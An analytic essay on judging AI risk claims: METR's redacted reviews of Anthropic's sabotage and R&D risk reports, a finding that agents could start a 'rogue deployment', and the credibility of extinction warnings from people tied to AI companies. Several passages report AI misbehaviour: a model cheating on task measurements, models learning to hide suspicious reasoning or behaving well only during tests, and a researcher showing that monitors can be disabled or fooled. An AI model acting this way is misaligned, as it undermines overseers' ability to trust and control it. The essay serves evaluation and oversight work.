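The checklist still exposed a mistake that readers of the public version had no way to catch. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and people and software check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out and misbehave anyway. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

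### Four tests of a redaction

Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions by four tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the tests again to the report on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what did the company remove? | Small passages on training, data filtering, differences between models, and research | Five passages |
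| Justification: are the stated reasons accurate? | Yes | Mostly, but two labels needed correcting |
| Balance: is the redaction reasonable, given the company's interests and the public's? | Yes | Yes, though part of one passage could have been public |
| Materiality: does the hidden text matter to any disagreement with the report? | Some of it mattered to METR's assessment | It had little influence on METR's conclusions |

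In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic gave a reason for each redaction in a footnote, labeling four "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons". METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It also thought the public safety label should have mentioned operational security. These corrections are small, but only someone who has read the redacted text could make them. Accurate labels matter because readers forgive secrecy about a danger more readily than secrecy about a product.

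The materiality test is the most useful to the public. If the hidden text doesn't matter, readers can judge the argument from the public version; otherwise, they know they are relying on METR. In 2025, for example, the hidden details about computing and about the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1 affected METR's assessment. METR recommended summarizing them, and Anthropic's final report at least told readers that METR had seen them.

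However, the tests cover only text a company removes from a report, not facts it never included. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about Opus 4.6, and METR did not review whether each answer should have been public. One answer concerned an experiment on whether the model could carry out a suspicious task without attracting attention. Anthropic said the experiment had flaws and the model had probably done worse than reported. This slightly reassured METR about the model but made it slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

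### A reassuring conclusion with weak support

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it objected to much of the reasoning. Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR was uncertain, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only while the test lasts. METR also noticed minor misbehavior that Anthropic had missed in its assessment. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found that Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 attempts, compared with five for its predecessor, though it checked the two models slightly differently.

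The evidence about the model's abilities was also weak. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none believed the model could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally said this was likely or already possible, before Anthropic followed up with them.

METR examined the survey again in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One of the five employees had never directly answered no, but Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%.

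METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed that the risk was very low based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research in the months since its release. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence here, since many people were using the model and some would have noticed, but a company can't have this kind of evidence for a model it hasn't yet released.

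Anthropic revised its sabotage report after reading METR's draft review, which allowed METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions, and METR (2026) recommends the review of the original. That review is the better choice because someone who read only the later one might think Anthropic had made the stronger argument without help.

### Would the method carry an alarm?

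METR agreed in all of these reviews that the risk was low, so Anthropic had little reason to suppress them. It could have done so in 2026, because the agreement for the Opus 4.6 reviews let it veto publication as well as redact confidential information. It used neither power against METR's criticisms, and the only change was that METR made one minor objection less revealing. But those criticisms were far less damaging to Anthropic than a finding that it should stop using its best model would be.

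Anthropic let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one never appeared. Companies in METR's next project could back out less noticeably.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and shared confidential information about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which confidential details METR could publish. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

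METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have made it hard to shut down, but METR expected this to become more plausible within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. (The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning.)

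METR was able to publish a moderate warning about four companies, but it made concessions to get their cooperation. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. If six companies had started and two had left because the findings were bad, readers would have seen the same list of four. The companies could also redact or anonymize details about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions, so several interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

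METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report is therefore more useful as a warning about the industry than as a guide to which company is most careless. One reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR deserves credit for listing its concessions, since outsiders could not have discovered most of them.

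The Frontier Risk Report opens with a redaction statement that applies the materiality test to the whole document. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

### When the hidden evidence mattered

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the statement that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, people will have less time to find and fix its dangers.

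Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers could check part of the argument. METR published an estimate, based on a combined index of test scores, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to tests than others. The rest of the argument depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, and METR said much of that evidence had several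 plausible interpretations.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason is believable, and it serves both safety and Anthropic's business. But it also makes the evidence for alarming reviews harder to publish. Evidence that a model is weak gives competitors little, while evidence that a company's research has suddenly sped up may show them how to do the same. The hidden text had little influence on METR's reassuring conclusion about Opus 4.6 but a lot on this worrying one. Two cases don't prove a pattern, but these incentives would lead companies to withhold more of the evidence behind worrying conclusions.

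The warning still reached the public, and ABC News covered it on the day of publication in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the warning had led many people to expect dramatic progress sooner. Mowshowitz already thought the acceleration was obvious, so his account is weak evidence that METR persuaded skeptics.

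METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There it gave an estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. In 2002, officials' public statements about Iraq's weapons similarly left out the qualifiers in the US assessment. A reviewer who has read both versions can point out such differences.

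### How independent is METR?

Anthropic did not pay METR for the November assessment, but it let METR use its models for free, which METR did mostly to analyze data. METR relies on donations. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet this standard, but it cannot do this work without the models, documents and staff interviews that AI companies provide. An evaluator that wants to keep its access may soften a criticism even if it takes no money from the company, and METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report suggests this happens to a small extent.

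The companies' power over what METR publishes has varied widely.

| Published | Subject | What the companies could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Review the text for confidential information | No changes |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6: sabotage | Redact or veto | METR reworded one minor objection |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6: automated research | Redact or veto | No redactions |
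| May 2026 | Agents at four companies | Redact their own information or leave silently | Some supporting details removed |
| September 2026 | Tests of Claude Opus 5.5 | Review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final text |
| October 2026 | August report: misalignment | Redact or veto | No redactions |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's pace of research | Redact, but METR could disclose this | Most of the key evidence removed |

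METR (2026) disclosed the September arrangement in a note. The arrangement is hard to reconcile with independence, because readers cannot tell which sentences Anthropic changed. The November terms are much better. Anthropic could remove confidential facts, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed facts.

In most of the earlier reviews, Anthropic also set the scope, because METR was responding to an argument that Anthropic had written. METR's October review was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Readers do know who wrote that review, whereas people in 2009 could not find out who was advising the WHO. Anthropic has since started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This should make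 it easier for METR to choose its own questions, but the access is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the answers can decline the next review.

A reviewer chosen by someone other than the company's managers would be more independent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and recommends that it do so next time.

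Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was expressing a personal view. Other scientists need to see the evidence and methods to judge an investigation. If investigators publish only a conclusion, nobody can tell whether they did a good job, and a company could get away with choosing friendly investigators.

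Cotra's example is METR's August 2026 report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. METR did not publish everything, but Cotra says a careful reader's interpretation of the report is "about as good as mine". METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incident to a US Senate subcommittee in September. His written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), also covers patterns across the industry. METR could give that warning more easily than the one in November, because the incident had already happened and other people knew about it.

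### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

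These duties correspond to METR's tests of scope and justification. The law requires a company to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in its risk assessments, but not to say whether the redacted text matters to its conclusions or to have an outsider check. A company could therefore comply while redacting its most important evidence, as long as it accurately described that evidence as a trade secret. The five-year rule would be more useful if companies also published a hash of the unredacted report.

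In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger rule, the RAISE Act, which would have let state officials ask for a company's safety plan with almost nothing removed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to give the EU's AI Office their reports on the riskiest models without redactions, except where national security laws require them. The public gets at most a summary, which leaves out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken the safeguards. The AI Office can therefore do some of what METR does, and a company that has signed cannot simply decline the next review. But the code does not require the office to tell the public whether the withheld parts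 matter.

### Proving a result without revealing the test

Researchers are also working on ways to prove a test result without revealing the model or the questions. One is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers they used. An AI company could use one to prove that a particular model gave the answers behind a published score.

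These proofs take a lot of computing. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that their method could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per run, a test of 1,000 questions with one run each would take more than ten days on the same equipment. The most capable models are much larger, and they need a separate run for every word or part of a word they write. The company would also still see the questions, because it has to run the model on them. Hiding the questions would require further encryption, which would slow the test even more.

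A faster method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip. The company loads its encrypted model, the evaluator loads encrypted questions, and the enclave releases only the agreed results and a signed record of which program ran. Neither side sees the other's secrets, but both have to trust the chip. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to the machine could use cheap equipment to extract the secret keys from several leading designs, which is a serious weakness if the AI company owns the machine.

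Both methods could help with biology tests, where the questions are dangerous and the score is a simple number. They would have added little to METR's reviews of Opus 4.6. METR's main objections were that the model might have recognized Anthropic's tests and that the employee survey offered poor choices. A proof that Anthropic had calculated its results correctly would not have revealed either problem.

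## The extinction warnings of autumn 2026: warners with a stake

METR could read the evidence behind Anthropic's risk reports and tell the public whether it mattered. The most widely read AI warnings of 2026 left much less for a reviewer to examine because they were mostly judgments about the future. Many of the people who made them also had ties to companies that gain from seeming powerful.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning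 a superintelligence. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Coxon's post had 142 million views within two days.

Coxon did not claim to reveal a hidden test result. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the competitive pressure they are under, but not fake. VandeHei and Allen say that the companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future models months ahead. This early access is a good reason to believe insiders about what next year's models will do, but it helps them much less in forecasting the next ten years.

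Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and had announced on June 1 that it had filed draft papers (Anthropic, 2026). In its prospectus, published on October 26, Anthropic said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who had pioneered a standard method for training chatbots, had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board when he told an audience in Toronto on November 9 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). Anthropic's share offering followed on November 19.

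### Alarm as advertising

Critics were already describing Anthropic's warnings as marketing. After the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", according to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026). In 2009, critics of the World Health Organization similarly suspected that drug companies were behind its pandemic alarm.

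The most careful version of the charge is that a warning helps to sell AI whether or not the person giving it intends that, and it does not accuse anyone of lying. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". Companies with enormous valuations have to persuade investors and customers that their product is very powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilization. Customers may conclude that such a product can also handle everyday tasks like email. Serazio adds that an open letter of 2023 made much the same pleas as Coxon, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed.

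Some critics call this "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) complains that Coxon barely explained how AI would wipe out humanity, and that journalists repeated round numbers without asking where they came from. Jones does take seriously the risk that AI could build biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and thinks that exaggeration makes people less able to judge such risks.

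Investment followed the 2023 letter, but models also got much better, which would have attracted investors anyway. In September, nobody could measure how a warning affected Anthropic's value, because its shares were not yet publicly traded. Now they are, so researchers can compare the share price just before and just after an employee's warning, adjusting for how similar companies' shares moved that day. If warnings are good advertising to investors, the price should tend to rise.

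The prospectus is a poor test of whether Anthropic is sincere. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, while listing an extra one does it almost no harm, so a sincere company and a cynical one would both mention extinction. A report about a more ordinary risk is more informative. According to Gizmodo, CNBC learned before publication that the prospectus would list the public's hostility to AI as a key risk to the business. If so, Anthropic expected fear of AI to hurt its business, though it could still gain from the same fear among investors.

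Some of the alarming news also made the companies look careless. ifeng's *AI Companies Keep Warning of Doomsday* (2026), a Chinese report on a debate among TechCrunch editors, says Kirsten Korosec thought investors might read danger as a sign of technical leadership. Her colleague Sean O'Kane did not think recent incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, looked like publicity. He thought such cases suggested that some companies did not fully understand how their models behave.

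### What Coxon gave up

Coxon resigned two months before he would have owned any Anthropic shares. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that employees have to stay six months to own shares and that he had been there for four. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Giving up the shares was a fairly good costly signal, because somebody who only wanted attention could have waited two months, collected the shares and then posted the same message. But the signal has weaknesses. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, which could gain from a general belief that AI is powerful, although he attacked OpenAI by name, which could have the opposite effect. He also got an enormous audience. And a person who simply disliked the job would have given up the same shares.

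Even a perfect signal of this kind would show only that Coxon was sincere, not that he was right. It also would not answer Serazio's argument, because a sincere warning can still be an advertisement.

Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up nothing comparable. But shortly before his employer offered shares to the public, he said publicly that the company had no plan for its central safety problem, an admission that someone writing an advertisement would probably have left out.

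Companies can also send costly signals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how countries might reassure each other about powerful AI, distinguishes sunk costs from tying hands. A sunk cost is incurred at the start, whatever happens next, like Coxon's shares. Tying hands means making a commitment that will be costly to break. An AI company could tie its hands by promising to stop training under stated conditions, but the promise means little if the company can withdraw it with few consequences. The Next Web notes that Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its safety policy in February.

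Many people doubted the warnings for a simpler reason, which VandeHei and Allen gave as the obvious response: "Then why are you racing to build it?" The companies usually answer that if they stopped, somebody less careful would take the lead. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said much the same about China that week, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A frightened company and a greedy one could both give this answer, so continuing to build is only weak evidence of what a company believes.

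### Regulators and researchers outside the companies

Warnings would be a risky sales technique, because politicians might believe them and regulate AI. Within two days of Coxon's post, Representative Ted Lieu had renewed a call for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing on AI's dangers. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who usually stresses beating China, said AI needed guardrails.

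Critics reply that regulation would suit the biggest companies, which can afford to comply, but that depends on the rule. Expensive paperwork could keep small rivals out, but Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence and halting data center construction, which would hurt the leaders most. The government can also act without a new law. In June, according to The Next Web, the White House used national security powers to force Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline worldwide. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, treated this power as a problem for the share offering.

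Warnings could also hurt a company in court, since anyone who sues it can quote them. These risks make it hard to believe that the warnings were only a bid for profit, though some executives may have expected the publicity to be worth the risk.

People with no AI product to sell have said similar things. In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios' *First look*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton said at the Toronto lectures that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Field, *‘Sock puppets’*, 2026). This weakens the claim that the companies invented the fear, but it is not fully independent support, since these people read the same research and many know each other.

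Christiano has a stake, since he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, but he said he was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also argued that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thought could take 6 to 12 months. A company that wanted only to advertise its power would not ask for such a pause.

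Experts as a group are less focused on extinction than the headlines suggested. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to pick, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%. These results are compatible with Hubinger's view, because an expert can think that disinformation will do more harm by 2030 and still see a 10% chance of extinction by 2036.

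James Lewis, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, dismisses the fear as the latest in a series of mistaken panics, such as the 1960s predictions of famine. Past failed predictions are a fair reason to start out skeptical. But Lewis lists only failures and leaves out warnings that proved right, such as those about the ozone layer.

### What "over 10%" can mean

Hubinger's figure expresses how strongly he believes that AI will wipe out humanity. It is not a frequency, because there are no past cases to count. Under the cost-loss rule, a 10% risk of extinction would justify very expensive precautions. But Hubinger did not derive the figure in his post, so a skeptic cannot tell which assumption to dispute. "Over 10%" is also only a lower limit, so it could mean 11% or 90%.

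The numbers in the news that fall did not all refer to the same thing.

| Warner | Event | Period | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | more than 10% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | AI destroys humanity | not given | 10% to 25% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | 1 year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if development continues as fast as possible | 3 years | "something like a coin flip" |

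Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge and nobody could stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but a takeover is not the same as extinction, so his numbers can be much higher than Hubinger's without the two disagreeing. His one-year figure, "more like 10% than 1%", is also vaguer than the headlines made it seem. If it means closer in ratio, anything above about 3% fits.

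One check on such numbers is whether they agree with each other. A 50% risk over three years is about 21% a year if the risk is steady. That is compatible with Christiano's statement that the one-year risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. His forecasts are therefore consistent with each other, but they could still be badly wrong.

Extinction forecasts cannot be judged by their outcomes, because only survivors can calculate the scores. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), where lower is better. If humanity survives the decade, a 10% forecast of extinction scores 0.01 and a 1% forecast scores 0.0001. Survivors will therefore always find that the lowest forecast scored best, even if the true risk was 10%.

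Publishing how an estimate was derived would help, because people can check some of the steps. Christiano also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. If he thought superintelligence would lead to a takeover 30% of the time, multiplying the two would give 10%. The 30% is invented for this example, but the one-third is Christiano's, and by November 2027 people will know whether superintelligence arrived, provided they agree on what counts. Hubinger could also make his estimate easier to check by listing what he expects to see by 2028 and what would lower the estimate. Russell Alexander asked for something similar about swine flu in 1976.

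### Why a rival's warning looks like a trick

Competing AI companies have an extra reason to doubt each other. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats the problem as a game between two labs. Each lab has a private warning system and decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab gains ground if its warning persuades its rival to slow down, so it has a reason to exaggerate, and the rival has a reason to suspect exaggeration.

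The paper's first result is that both labs wait for a higher risk than they should before acting, because they fear losing their place in the race. The cost-loss rule gives a simplified version. If a safety project costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20, it is worth doing when the risk is above 5%. If a lab that acts alone also loses a lead worth 9, its cost rises to 10 and its threshold to 50%. At a risk of 30%, both labs would be better off if both acted, but neither will go first.

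The second result is that a lab can make its warning less believable by showing only the most alarming evidence. Suppose a test gives an alarming result half of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. A rival who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the danger is real should raise that to 83% after seeing an alarming result from a single test chosen in advance. But if the lab ran 20 such tests independently and showed only the worst result, it would have had an 88% chance of finding an alarming one even if there were no danger. The rival should then raise the estimate only to about 53%.

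According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is already close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A lab could report every result, including the reassuring ones, and give the rival the test to run on its own models. An extinction estimate without a derivation is the least credible kind of warning, because the rival has no test to run.

The model is theoretical and doesn't study what labs have done. It includes only two labs, while the real race involves more companies and several governments, which can check a lab's evidence or force it to act.

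A rival that does believe a warning may speed up in response. Ding models a lab that can prove it has found a danger, such as a model that finds serious software flaws. Advanced labs make such findings more often, so a rival that sees the proof has reason to think it is falling behind. Suppose speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the other lab is ahead and 2 if it is not, and confirming the danger reduces either value by 6. The rival then gains from speeding up if it thinks the other lab is more than 50% likely to be ahead.

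In Ding's model, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even when they speed up the rival, if a lab's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. That guarantee can fail if the lab gets some other reward, such as a higher share price, so a commercial motive could do harm even when a warning is true. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel can make rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning. But that result assumes the rival could still catch up. If the lead were too large, the same news might discourage the rival.

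### What the public made of the warnings

Most Americans were worried before Coxon resigned. In October 2025 a YouGov survey for Yahoo News found that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In mid-September 2026 Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that 63% feared this outcome, and at the end of the month Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These figures don't establish a rising trend because the questions were different, and someone can be somewhat concerned about an event they think unlikely.

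Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March. In September, 53% said that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed. The September warnings therefore did not noticeably worsen people's views of AI in everyday life, though this is weak evidence about whether they raised fear of extinction. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had been 40% in 2023.

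The same Quinnipiac poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% must have been both concerned and distrustful. Some may fear AI more because they distrust the people in charge of it. The result suggests that a chief executive is a poor choice of messenger, but it does not show how far people believe a researcher who quits, because the question was about company leaders. The poll also found that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

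Polls like these cannot show how a warning affects the people who hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that researchers have done comparatively little work on how hearing the arguments changes audiences' minds.

The evidence is better on whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already doing. Jones suspects that such talk masks copyright theft, bias and environmental damage, and the TechCrunch editor Anthony Ha worried that jobs and energy use would get less attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with.

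The Quinnipiac results fit this. Even after three weeks of extinction headlines, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. But Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals worry about, not what newspapers print or what Congress has time for. Even if senators worry about both kinds of harm, a hearing on one can take time from the other.
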